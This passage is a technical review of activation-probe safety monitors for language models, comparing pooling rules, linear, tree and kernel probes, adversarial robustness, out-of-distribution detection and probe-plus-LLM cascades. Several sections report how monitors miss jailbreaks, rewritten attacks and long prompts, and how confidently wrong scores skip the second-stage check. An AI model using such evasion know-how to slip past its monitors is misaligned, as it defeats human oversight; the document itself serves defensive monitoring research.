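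Training on long prompts cut the plain attention probe's misses on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34% without any change to its pooling rule, so the architecture can handle long prompts when trained on them. But this training cost 22 times as much. The activations for all the long prompts don't fit in the memory of the processors that train the probe, so the system has to keep moving them in and out. The selected probe did almost as well overall without this extra cost. Its weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts.

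An automated search also arrived at maximum pooling. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best ones, tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from a plain attention probe. Both designs that the team tested further take a maximum over tokens. The later one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of ordinary long prompts. This is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the search used some long prompts to score its candidates.

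### Where the evidence is in the text

Mean pooling did well in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Their training data was about 8,000 short texts written by GPT-4o in four languages and several tones and styles. GPT-4o also scored how high the stakes were in each text. The researchers removed ambiguous texts and those that a simple word-counting classifier could label from a few telltale words.

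The six test sets were quite different from this training data. Five contained text from natural sources, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations with an assistant, and the sixth contained synthetic examples of models using software tools. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for pooling linear token scores computed from Llama-3.3-70B activations: mean, maximum, last token, a rolling window of 40 tokens, attention, and a "softmax" rule that gives higher-scoring tokens more weight. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with only small differences between them, and last-token pooling consistently did poorly.

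The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916 on the six test sets, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test texts, so part of the probe's performance may come from learning how GPT-4o labels high-stakes cases. Checks against human labels showed substantial agreement, which makes this less of a worry.

The results for mean pooling don't conflict with those from Gemini. These texts had at most 4,000 tokens, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole situation, so averaging combines evidence from many tokens. The probe could still miss evidence that was in one place. In one handwritten test, the user asked for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street, and the harmless part lowered the score.

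*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) varied the pooling rule and the linear probe separately, using Llama-3.1-8B. The probes were trained on part of the same high-stakes data and tested on conversations with an assistant. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 with mean pooling and about 0.69 with the last token. The difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.737 with mean pooling. Changing the pooling rule therefore lowered AUROC more than twice as much as changing the probe.

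The order reversed for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. In the training data, the replies follow a template and differ mainly in the last word or two, such as whether they place Bishkek in Germany or Kyrgyzstan. On new questions about arithmetic, the difference-of-means probe on the last token was best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the two mean-pooled probes were worst. Bajwa and Poesio didn't check whether the probes had merely learned to notice when a reply repeats the user's answer. The scores may therefore overstate how well the probes detect sycophancy, although averaging would dilute the repetition cue just as much.

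The best rule for combining tokens can vary between tasks in the same study. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) tested probes for environmental, social and governance topics in company texts. Using only the last token worked best for the environmental task, and taking each coordinate's maximum over the tokens worked best for the social and governance tasks.

### What pooling hides about linear and nonlinear probes

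The Gemini results can't show whether nonlinear probes are better than linear ones. On multi-turn conversations, the attention probe had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the mean-pooled linear probe, so it probably ranked the conversations better. But it differs from the linear probe in both its small network and its pooling rule. Kramár and colleagues define a mean-pooled network, which would separate the two effects, but their main results don't include it.

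Their comparison on ordinary datasets has a similar problem. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B for some of the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, with training and test examples from the same source, and used that study's logistic regression as a baseline. Their own linear probe did much worse than the baseline on some tasks. The table gives AUROC.

| Task | Earlier logistic regression | Their linear probe | Their attention probe |
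|---|---|---|---|
| News about technology | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| News about politics | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Justice | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Kramár and colleagues attribute their standard linear probe's weaker results to its training settings, which they had tuned for larger probes. Pooling may be a better explanation, since their probe averages over all tokens while the earlier logistic regression used the last token. Poor training should have hurt the news tasks as well, but the two linear probes perform about equally on those. Words about politics or technology occur throughout a news article, so an average works well. A judgement about ethics or truth depends on how the parts of the text fit together, and the model's activations may not represent that until the last token. If this is right, pooling accounts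 for almost all of the 0.33 gap between the linear and attention probes on virtue ethics, since a linear probe on the last token reaches 0.99.

The high-stakes study uses only linear token scores, so it doesn't mix the effects of networks and pooling, but it also doesn't compare linear scores with nonlinear ones. Neither study tested trees or kernel methods. A fair comparison would use the same tokens and pooling rule for every classifier and report whether pooling came before or after scoring.

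### Trees in a working monitor

At least one published production monitor uses trees. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds personal information in English and Japanese messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Llama-3.1-8B processes each message alongside the main model, a sparse autoencoder converts its activations into features, and a random forest labels every token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. The system needs no pooling rule because it has to find the specific words to remove.

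To protect customers' privacy, the team trained its probes only on synthetic messages. They tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost. A random forest worked best on the autoencoder features and XGBoost on the raw activations. On real messages, the probes on autoencoder features kept considerably more of their recall (the share of personal information found) than those on raw activations. The team also tried a random forest on the raw activations, so the advantage seems to come more from the features than from the type of tree ensemble. Goodfire gives no separate results for logistic regression, so it is unclear whether the trees lost less performance under the shift than a linear probe would have.

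The system also limits the effect of length by splitting messages into overlapping pieces of at most 128 tokens. Activation vectors tend to have larger norms later in a text, and Goodfire warns that this can stop a probe from generalising. The growth could cause errors in linear probes, trees and RBF classifiers.

Anthropic's monitor against jailbreaks, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses a linear probe that reads activations from several layers. The probe screens every exchange, and a classifier that needs more compute then checks the suspicious ones. During training, Anthropic averages the probe's scores over a sliding window so that a single odd token can't make a whole exchange look harmful. It also gives more weight in the loss to the tokens that matter most for the label, because an exchange can begin harmlessly and become harmful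 later. Google's published designs use linear scores or small neural networks. Neither company describes a kernel method in its production monitor.

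## What changes when someone searches for the classifier's errors?

A monitor with a low average error rate may still make many errors that a search could find. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of evading the monitor, 300 attempts would produce at least one miss with 95% probability. Real attempts aren't independent, and someone who learns from each failure may need far fewer.

Robustness research therefore measures a worst case. It sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on how far an input may move, and counts the input as an error if any move within that limit leads to a wrong decision:

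$$\text{worst-case error}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ makes the decision at } x_i+\delta \text{ wrong}\big]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the ordinary error rate.

The two measures can differ greatly when there are many coordinates. In the earlier example of a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates, with $\lVert w\rVert = 1$ and class means 4 units apart, a random displacement of length 2 typically changes the score by only 0.03. A displacement of the same length straight toward the boundary changes it by 2. If every input moves that far in its worst direction, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 50%.

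### The smallest change that alters a decision

For a linear probe with a threshold of 0, the distance from an activation to the boundary is

$$d(x) = \frac{|s(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

No shorter move can change the decision, because $w^\top\delta$ is never larger than $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$. In the two-coordinate example, the probe $x_1 - 0.6\,x_2$ gives the positive centre $(2,0)$ a score of 2, and its weights have length 1.17, so the distance to the decision boundary is $2/1.17 = 1.71$. Without the weight on the nuisance coordinate, the distance would be 2. That weight cancels noise on ordinary inputs, but it also lets someone searching for errors change the score through a second coordinate.

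For a single tree, each leaf is a box. If a box has lower edges $l_j$ and upper edges $u_j$, its distance from $x$ is

$$\sqrt{\sum_j \max(l_j - x_j,\; 0,\; x_j - u_j)^2}$$

The smallest change that flips a tree's prediction is the distance from the input to the nearest leaf with the other label. A program can find it by checking every leaf once. The example's tree has only one other leaf, which starts at $x_1 = 0$, so the distance from $(2,0)$ is 2.

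Overfitting can greatly reduce this distance with little effect on average accuracy. The thin box around a mislabelled positive at $x_1 = -3$ puts a positive leaf about 1 unit from the negative centre, down from 2. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) searched for the size of change that would alter about 10% of a random forest's correct decisions. Consistent with the effect of overfitting, smaller changes were enough when the trees were deeper on three of the four datasets whose results they plot, while adding more trees made little difference.

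The RBF classifier's boundary also lies halfway between the centres when the threshold is 0, so the distance from $(2,0)$ is again 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the positive region shrinks to roughly a circle of radius 1.2 around the positive centre. A move of that length in any direction, even one unrelated to the label, then takes the input below the threshold. A linear probe's boundary lies on only one side of the input, whatever the threshold.

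### Why ensembles are hard to check

In an ensemble, one change to the input can change the leaf it reaches in many trees at once. A boosted ensemble of 150 trees with 64 leaves each has about $10^{271}$ combinations of leaves. Most are impossible because the leaves' boxes don't overlap, but finding the nearest combination that changes the decision is still NP-hard in general.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) proves that deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score is NP-complete. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into an ensemble. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each input coordinate stands for a variable, with values above 0.5 meaning "true", and each clause becomes a small tree. The tree outputs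 1 if its clause is true and minus the total number of clauses if it is false. The ensemble adds these outputs, so a single false clause makes the score negative, and some input has a positive score exactly when the formula has a solution. Finding the nearest such input is at least as hard.

This is a worst-case result, and general-purpose optimisation software can solve the problem exactly for many real ensembles. But Gerlach and colleagues found that the solving time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both the number of trees and their depth.

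Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, use a faster method that gives a guarantee but not always an exact answer. They add up the lowest outputs that each tree could give within the limit. If the total is positive, no allowed move can change a positive classification to negative. The total can be too pessimistic because different trees may reach their lowest outputs through incompatible moves. For example, one tree's output may fall only if $x_1$ rises and another's only if $x_1$ falls, but the sum counts both drops. For trees with a single split, they handle all the splits on each coordinate together, which gives the exact answer quickly.

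A very small change to the input can reverse the prediction of even an accurate ensemble. In the earlier example, where a signal was spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, a majority vote of one-split trees was 94.5% accurate and the best linear probe 97.7%. A typical positive input gets about 51 votes more than half. With so many coordinates, about 51 of the values that produce positive votes lie within 0.03 of their cut-offs. Moving only these values across their cut-offs removes the majority and takes a displacement of length 0.13, whereas changing the linear probe's prediction takes a displacement of length 2.

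The comparison changes if the limit applies to the largest change in any one coordinate. Changing the output of either the linear probe or the vote then takes about 0.031 per coordinate. Averaging over many different cut-offs on each coordinate would also bring the ensemble's robustness closer to the linear probe's when measured by ordinary distance. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends on how the change is measured.

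### A zero gradient does not move the boundary

A decision tree's score is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Many tests of neural networks search for errors by following the gradient. On a tree, such a test has no direction to follow and finds no errors, which a careless tester could report as perfect robustness. This would happen in the two-coordinate example even though the boundary is 2 units away.

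A classifier can seem robust because it lacks the useful gradients that many attacks follow, even though other attacks still fool it. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) warn in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that trees' lack of smoothness might make people think they are more robust than neural networks. The paper's experiments show that small changes to the input fool trees too.

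Methods that need no gradient can also overestimate robustness. Chen and colleagues tested the same boosted trees with an exact solver and with a search that uses only the model's outputs. The trees classified handwritten digits as 2 or 6, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The search found errors at an average change of 0.168 per pixel, but the solver found that the smallest change that causes an error averaged 0.064. An error found by search gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, because there may be a closer error that the search missed.

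### Trees, kernels and linear models on the same images

Kantchelian and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier on telling 2s from 6s. Boosted trees, a random forest and an RBF support vector machine all had test errors of 0.20% to 0.25%, while two linear models had 1.5%. They then looked for the smallest change that would alter each model's decision on 100 images that every model classified correctly. They measured changes in four ways, including the number of altered pixels and Euclidean distance.

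By all four measures, the two tree ensembles needed the smallest image changes to cause an error, although they made about a sixth as many ordinary errors as the linear models. The RBF classifier appeared to need the largest changes, but its distances come from a best-effort search, so the true minimum could be smaller. The distances for the trees and linear models are exact. Among the linear models, the one with an L1 penalty was more fragile than the one with an L2 penalty because its large weights are concentrated on a few pixels.

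This evidence comes from images and may exaggerate how weak trees are on activations. Over 80% of the pixels in these images are exactly 0 or 1, and Andriushchenko and Hein found that normally trained trees put cut-offs very close to those values, so a tiny change can push many pixels across a cut-off at once. Activations vary continuously, so fewer values should be that close to a cut-off, although the calculation with 4,096 coordinates shows that a few may be enough to cause an error.

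### What robust training gains and costs

A normal tree algorithm picks the split that best separates the training examples as given. Chen and colleagues instead assume that any example within $\varepsilon$ of the cut-off may land on either side, and pick the split that does best under the most harmful moves. In their ten-point illustration, the normal split classifies 80% of the points correctly, but small moves can make it wrong on all of them. Another split classifies only 70% correctly, but its accuracy stays at 70% under any such moves.

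Andriushchenko and Hein train boosted trees against worst-case changes to the input by minimising an upper bound on the loss under those changes. The table gives their results for trees of depth 4. All features run from 0 to 1, and the limit is the most that each feature can change.

| Task | Limit | Ordinary error, normal → robust | Worst-case error, normal → robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% → 0.7% | 89.6% → 3.8% |
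| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7% → 3.6% | 99.8% → 8.0% |
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% → 0.7% | 81.0% → 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7% → 27.3% | 55.2% → 35.7% |
| cod-rna (eight features) | 0.025 | 3.4% → 6.9% | 37.6% → 21.3% |
| Speed-limit sign, 30 or 70 | 0.031 | 14.2% → 13.8% | 31.4% → 20.9% |

Robust training also made the fast guarantee more useful. On the handwritten digits, its upper bound on the worst-case error was 100% for normal trees, whose exact worst-case error was 89.6%. For the robust trees, the bound was 4.1% and the exact figure was 3.8%.

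The digits are an unusually favourable case. The robust trees placed nearly all their cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7, so a change of 0.3 can't move a pixel value of 0 or 1 across them. Activations have no such gap between low and high values, so cod-rna and diabetes are probably better guides. On cod-rna, robust training removed less than half of the worst-case error and doubled the ordinary error. Chen and colleagues' method reduced accuracy there even more, from 96.5% to 88.0%, and raised the average smallest change that causes an error only from 0.034 to 0.054.

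Protecting a model against one kind of change can weaken it against others. In every round of boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues added images to the training set with at most 28 of their 784 pixels altered. Changing the resulting model's decision took more altered pixels than for any other model in their comparison, and its accuracy on unaltered images was slightly better. But by the other three measures of the size of a change, smaller changes were enough to alter its decision than for the original trees.

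Linear probes need no special algorithm to train against the worst case, because it has a formula. If activations can move by up to $\varepsilon$, the lowest score a positive example can get is $s(x) - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, and a builder can train on that score directly. Training this way favours weights that are small relative to the separation they achieve, much as an ordinary L2 penalty does.

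### Guarantees for kernel methods

An RBF classifier has no such formula, but its slope has a limit. A single similarity never changes faster than $0.61/\sigma$ per unit of distance. If $\alpha$ is the total absolute weight on the stored points, an input with score $s$ is therefore at least

$$\frac{|s|\,\sigma}{0.61\,\alpha}$$

from a boundary at 0. In the two-coordinate example $\sigma = 1$, $\alpha = 2$ and the positive centre scores 1, so the guaranteed distance is 0.82. The true distance is 2. The guarantee is valid but loose, because it assumes that every similarity changes at its fastest rate all the way.

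*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) describes a more precise method. It gives each coordinate its allowed range of values and calculates a range that must contain the score. If that whole range lies on one side of the threshold, no allowed change can alter the decision. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For a linear classifier with two classes, the result is always conclusive. For an RBF kernel, each coordinate appears once for every support vector, and simple range arithmetic treats those appearances as if they could take different values, just as it would calculate that $x - x$ lies between $-2$ and 2 when $x$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The paper's method accounts for some of these repeated appearances but must still approximate the exponential.

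*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) computes a lower bound on the classifier's lowest possible score instead of searching for the exact minimum. If the bound is positive, the decision is safe. On 100 images per dataset, this method certified the same share of inputs as the earlier method for linear kernels and a larger share for RBF kernels. Both methods were tested on the same classifiers, so some of the earlier method's inconclusive results came from the verifier rather than a weakness in the kernel.

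Their results also show that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to worst-case performance. The classifiers for 0 against 1 and for 4 against 9 both got all 100 test images right, but the method could certify fewer images for 4 against 9, where the digits look more alike.

### From activations to text

None of these distances measures how many words someone would have to change. Kantchelian and colleagues chose digit images partly because each pixel can vary independently of the others. Someone writing to a language model chooses tokens, and the model computes all the coordinates of each activation together. Replacing one word may move an activation much further than any certified distance, and many points near the original activation may not correspond to any text.

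A guarantee on activations holds for every text whose activation stays within the limit, but nobody can tell from the limit which rewordings those are. The calculation also assumes that the correct label stays the same. An edit to a text matters for a monitor only if the request is still harmful afterwards, and the length of $\delta$ doesn't measure that. A tree ensemble with a distance of 0.13 could be harder to fool with real text than a linear probe with a distance of 2, if changes to the text move activations mostly along the probe's direction. A developer therefore has to test on text as well.

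### Jailbreaks and red teaming on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues also tested their cyberattack probes on two sets of altered attacks. The first applies publicly known jailbreaks to harmful prompts. For the second, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack in a new form, and an automated check confirmed that the monitored model's answer was harmful. The table adds ordinary short attacks and harmless security questions for comparison. Its last two rows show results for language models that judge each request directly.

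| Classifier | Ordinary attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 11.41% |
| Linear, moving-average maximum | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 16.78% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 10.07% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.8% | 3.94% | 17.45% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
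| AlphaEvolve, later design | 9.74% | 11.28% | 27.61% | 5.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 6.71% |

Testing on known jailbreaks was a poor substitute for a determined search for errors. The selected probe missed 8.58% of plain attacks but only 2.41% of jailbroken ones, so the jailbreaks made attacks easier for it to detect, perhaps because their odd wording raised the score. But it missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks. The plain attention probe and the linear probe with a moving-average maximum performed almost equally well on the jailbreaks, but the attention probe missed three times as many rewritten attacks.

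Pooling made a large difference, as it did with long prompts. Changing the pooling rule and choosing a new threshold cut the linear probes' miss rate on jailbreaks from 70.48% to 2.95%. However, the two probes that missed the fewest rewrites also flagged the most harmless security questions, just as they flagged the most harmless multi-turn conversations. Some of their apparent resistance to rewriting therefore comes from flagging security-related text more often, whether or not it is harmful.

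Language models can have the same weakness as probes. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed a third, even though Pro had written them.

A real search could find more errors than these figures show. Kramár and colleagues call the second set "adaptive red teaming", and an early version revised its prompts in response to feedback. They found that this worked no better than a single rewrite, so the final set contains one version of each attack, and every classifier is tested on the same texts. The comparison is therefore fair, but it measures average error on a difficult distribution. If someone could try several versions of each request, the share of requests with at least one missed version could only rise.

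Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. They suggest combining probes with measures that look at a user's whole activity. A search against a live monitor produces evidence for such measures, because failed attempts raise alarms. If the selected probe missed each rewrite independently 42% of the time, three attempts would have an 81% chance of including at least one miss, but also a 92% chance of raising at least one alarm.

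## Does a classifier's score show when an input is unlike its training data?

Usually it doesn't. A score shows which class an input resembles more, but the input may not be much like either. In the two-coordinate example, $(6,0)$ is 4 units from the nearest class centre, yet the linear probe gives it a probability of 0.998 and the tree gives it 0.98, the same as a typical positive.

The RBF classifier, whose intercept is 0, has a score of 0.0003 at $(6,0)$ and 0 at $(0,0)$, which is halfway between the classes. A score near the intercept could serve as a warning that an input is unlike anything in the training set, but it can also mean that the input is equally similar to examples of both classes. More training data would help with an unfamiliar input, but not with one whose label is truly ambiguous.

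### How a Gaussian process separates the two cases

A Gaussian process treats the score at every input as uncertain. Before any training, each score has a mean of 0 and the same variance, and the kernel determines how closely the scores at two inputs are correlated. Training gives each input a new mean, which has the same form as a kernel classifier's score, and a new variance:

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_x^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_x$$

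Here $k_x$ holds the similarities between $x$ and the training points, $K$ holds those between all pairs of training points, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the label noise. With the kernel and $\sigma_n^2$ fixed, the variance at $x$ depends on where the training points are, not on their labels. With an RBF kernel, it is 1 everywhere before any training data are included, and the data lower it only near training points. Henning and colleagues note that the subtracted term resembles an estimate of how densely the training data cover the area around $x$.

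Suppose the training set has one example at each class centre, plus a positive and a negative example at $(0,0)$. With a bandwidth of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the Gaussian process gives these results.

| Input | Mean score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| $(2,0)$, positive centre | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| $(0,0)$, mixed labels | 0 | 0.05 |
| $(6,0)$, far from the data | 0.0003 | 1.00 |

The mean scores at $(0,0)$ and $(6,0)$ are nearly the same, but the variances are very different. Without the two extra examples, the variance at $(0,0)$ would be 0.97, because the gap between the classes would also be unlike the training data.

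If the kernel's bandwidth is too narrow for activations with thousands of coordinates, nearly all similarities are close to zero. The variance is then close to 1 even for ordinary inputs, so a high variance no longer shows that an input is unlike the training data.

### Gaussian Process Probes

*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to probes on image models. Its probe gives each input a distribution over the probability that the input's label is positive. The distribution centres on 0.5 near two training examples with opposite labels. It returns to its starting shape far from the data, which in the paper's illustration has peaks at 0 and 1. Both distributions average 0.5, so a single probability would not distinguish the two cases.

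The kernel is the cosine of the angle between two activations after appending a 1 to each, rather than an RBF kernel, which makes the method a distribution over linear probes. In the two-coordinate example, this kernel would give $(6,0)$ almost no variance, because the scores at the two class centres determine a linear score everywhere on the line through them. It would give $(2,4)$ about 76% of the starting variance, because the training data contain no information about the second coordinate. The variance can therefore be used to detect inputs that differ in a new direction, but not inputs that go too far in a familiar one.

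In one experiment, Wang, Ku and colleagues randomly flipped half of the positive labels in a set of pictures of coloured shapes, so the correct probability was 0.5. The Gaussian process gave probabilities centred on 0.5, but an ensemble of 100 logistic regressions, each trained on a random resample of the same examples, gave probabilities near 0 or 1 once it had eight or more examples.

They also tested whether the variance could pick out unfamiliar images. On each task, the probe did about as well as the best of the alternatives, which included nearest-neighbour distances and the ensemble's disagreement. But the unfamiliar images were all random noise, which is much easier to detect than a new writing style or dataset.

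*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) compared the method with a linear probe on a harder test and added a new method, GAPA. GAPA replaces the nonlinear functions inside a network with Gaussian processes whose means equal the original outputs, so the network's predictions stay the same but gain a variance. It uses an RBF kernel and compares each input with only the 50 nearest stored points. The test was to recognise pictures of clothing as unfamiliar to a network trained on handwritten digits, and digits as unfamiliar to a network trained on clothing. The table gives the AUROC when the entropy of the predicted probabilities is used to flag unfamiliar images.

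| Method | Clothing unfamiliar | Digits unfamiliar | Calibration error on digits | Test time on digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.884 | 0.785 | 0.015 | 3.6 seconds |
| Gaussian process probe | 0.934 | 0.867 | 0.784 | about 6.5 hours |
| GAPA, faster version | 0.963 | 0.941 | 0.016 | 2.05 seconds |

The Gaussian process probe was better than the linear probe at spotting unfamiliar images, but its probabilities were far too low. It classified 97.8% of the digits correctly, and a calibration error of 0.784 implies that it gave its answers an average probability of only about 0.19.

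Entropy is also an imperfect signal because it is high for ambiguous inputs as well as unfamiliar ones, as Henning and colleagues point out. They recommend measuring how much the plausible functions disagree. For the Gaussian process probe, a disagreement measure raised AUROC from 0.867 to 0.962 when the unfamiliar inputs were digits, but lowered it from 0.934 to 0.904 when they were clothing.

Bergna and colleagues also tested whether GAPA could tell Wikipedia passages from other web text when applied to Llama-3.2-3B. With about 1,000 or more stored points, it did better than any single rescaling of the model's output scores could. This shows that activations can contain signs of an unfamiliar input that the output probabilities lack. However, GAPA measures uncertainty about the model's next token, not about a probe's label.

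### Checking the distance separately

A builder can also leave the probe alone and add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety classifier that measures how far an activation is from the average safe and average unsafe activation:

$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_c)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ gives less weight to displacement in directions where the training data vary more. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the system marks the input as unfamiliar, whatever its safety score. With equal variances of 1, the input $(8,10)$ from the earlier example is 11.7 units from the nearer centre, but the linear probe gives it the same score as that centre.

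*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes a way to detect unfamiliar inputs using boxes around the training activations. A decision tree's leaves are also boxes, but the outermost ones extend without limit in at least one direction. Closing them around the training data would let a tree detect that $(6,0)$ is unfamiliar.

Distance checks need a good estimate of what is normal. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated covariance covers only some directions. Wang, Ku and colleagues suggest this as a reason the Mahalanobis distance did worse in their tests. A distance check also can't catch a harmful request whose style puts its activation among those of the benign training examples.

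### When the trees in a forest disagree

The trees in a random forest can all agree on an input far from the training data, so their level of disagreement doesn't reliably show whether an input is unfamiliar. Take the earlier forest of one-split trees, with cut-offs on $x_1$ spread evenly between −1 and 1. At $(0,0)$, half of the trees give a probability of 0.98 and half give 0.02. At $(6,0)$, where there is no training data, every tree gives 0.98. Each tree puts $(6,0)$ in the same leaf as the positive training examples, and adding more trees wouldn't change this.

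Disagreement among the functions that fit the training data is a useful warning only if those functions differ away from that data. Henning and colleagues show this with a thought experiment in which there are only two candidate functions, which differ at every input. Once the training data rule one out, only one function is left, so there is no disagreement at any input, however far it is from the data.

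A forest's trees do disagree on some unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example where style and content almost always agreed, some trees would split on style and others on content, so they would disagree about a harmful request in a benign style. Disagreement may therefore reveal a new combination of familiar values, but not a value beyond the training range. It is less informative in a boosted ensemble, where each tree corrects the previous ones instead of predicting the label on its own.

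The linear probes in an ensemble can also agree for the wrong reason. In the experiment with flipped labels, the 100 logistic regressions gave more confident predictions when trained on two examples than when trained on more. Wang, Ku and colleagues call such an ensemble "confidently ignorant".

### Passing uncertain inputs to a language model

Several monitoring systems use the probe's score to decide which inputs need a second opinion. McKenzie and colleagues, who describe their system as the first to combine activation probes with language-model monitors in this way, rank a batch of inputs by the probe's uncertainty and send the most uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues instead set two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, which can be applied to each input as it arrives:

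$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's answer} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

Using the selected probe and passing about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). However, the error bars are wide and most overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best operating point from the test results, which slightly favours the combination. The evidence that the combination beats Flash is therefore weak, but there is much better evidence that it can roughly match Flash at a small fraction of the cost.

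Once the error reached its minimum, passing more inputs from the probe to Flash raised it again, probably because the two classifiers make different mistakes. For example, Flash flagged about twice as many harmless security questions as the probe, so it can misclassify some inputs that the probe had classified correctly.

### Polynomials that stop early

The second prediction can also come from the same activation, as in the cascade described earlier. Its truncated polynomial classifier adds the next term only while the probability lies between $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, up to degree five. Oldfield and colleagues train the classifier one degree at a time and freeze the earlier terms, so it can stop at any degree and still give a usable prediction.

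The training data is WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial. The table compares the full polynomial with a linear probe and a one-hidden-layer network of about the same size as the polynomial. Each cell gives F1 as a percentage, first on validation prompts taken from the training set and then on the separate test set.

| Model | Linear probe | Network | Polynomial |
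|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 → 88.0 | 98.3 → 88.5 | 98.3 → 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 → 85.5 | 97.6 → 85.5 | 97.6 → 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 → 86.7 | 98.2 → 87.9 | 98.1 → 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 → 83.2 | 97.1 → 83.8 | 97.2 → 84.5 |

The polynomial beat the linear probe on every test set, by 0.04 to 1.35 points. All the classifiers lost about ten points or more between validation and test, so the test prompts evidently differ from the training ones. The polynomial's 1.85-point validation lead for Qwen nearly disappeared on test, while its lead for gpt-oss grew.

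The polynomial also outperformed the linear probe on new datasets. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the version for Gemma caught 82.2% of toxic prompts and flagged 8.0% of the others, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and flagged 12.5%. A different threshold can't explain this advantage, because the polynomial did better on both measures. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, it caught 90.0% and the linear probe caught 85.4%, with similar false alarm rates of 32% to 33%. Oldfield and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to different definitions of harm, because they found some of the prompts labeled harmless reasonable to flag.

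These results are for the full polynomial. Stopping early with suitable values of $\tau$ often gave nearly the same F1 on WildGuardMix and used only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

### Confident errors never reach the second stage

Both designs assume that the first score is uncertain when it is wrong. An attack that scores below $\tau_1$ never reaches the language model, so the share of attacks that the whole system misses is

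$$\Pr(s \le \tau_1) + m\,\Pr(\tau_1 < s < \tau_2)$$

where both probabilities are for attacks and $m$ is the share of the passed-on attacks that the language model misses. Even a perfect language model can't reduce the first term.

Suppose a linear probe's scores average 2 for attacks and −2 for harmless inputs, with a standard deviation of 1, and the system sends inputs that score between −1 and 1 to a language model. Before any shift, only 0.1% of attacks score below −1. If a shift lowers every score by 2.5, 31% of attacks score below −1 and get through, however good the language model is, because it never sees them. The system is still much better than the probe alone, which would miss 69% of attacks with a threshold of 0.

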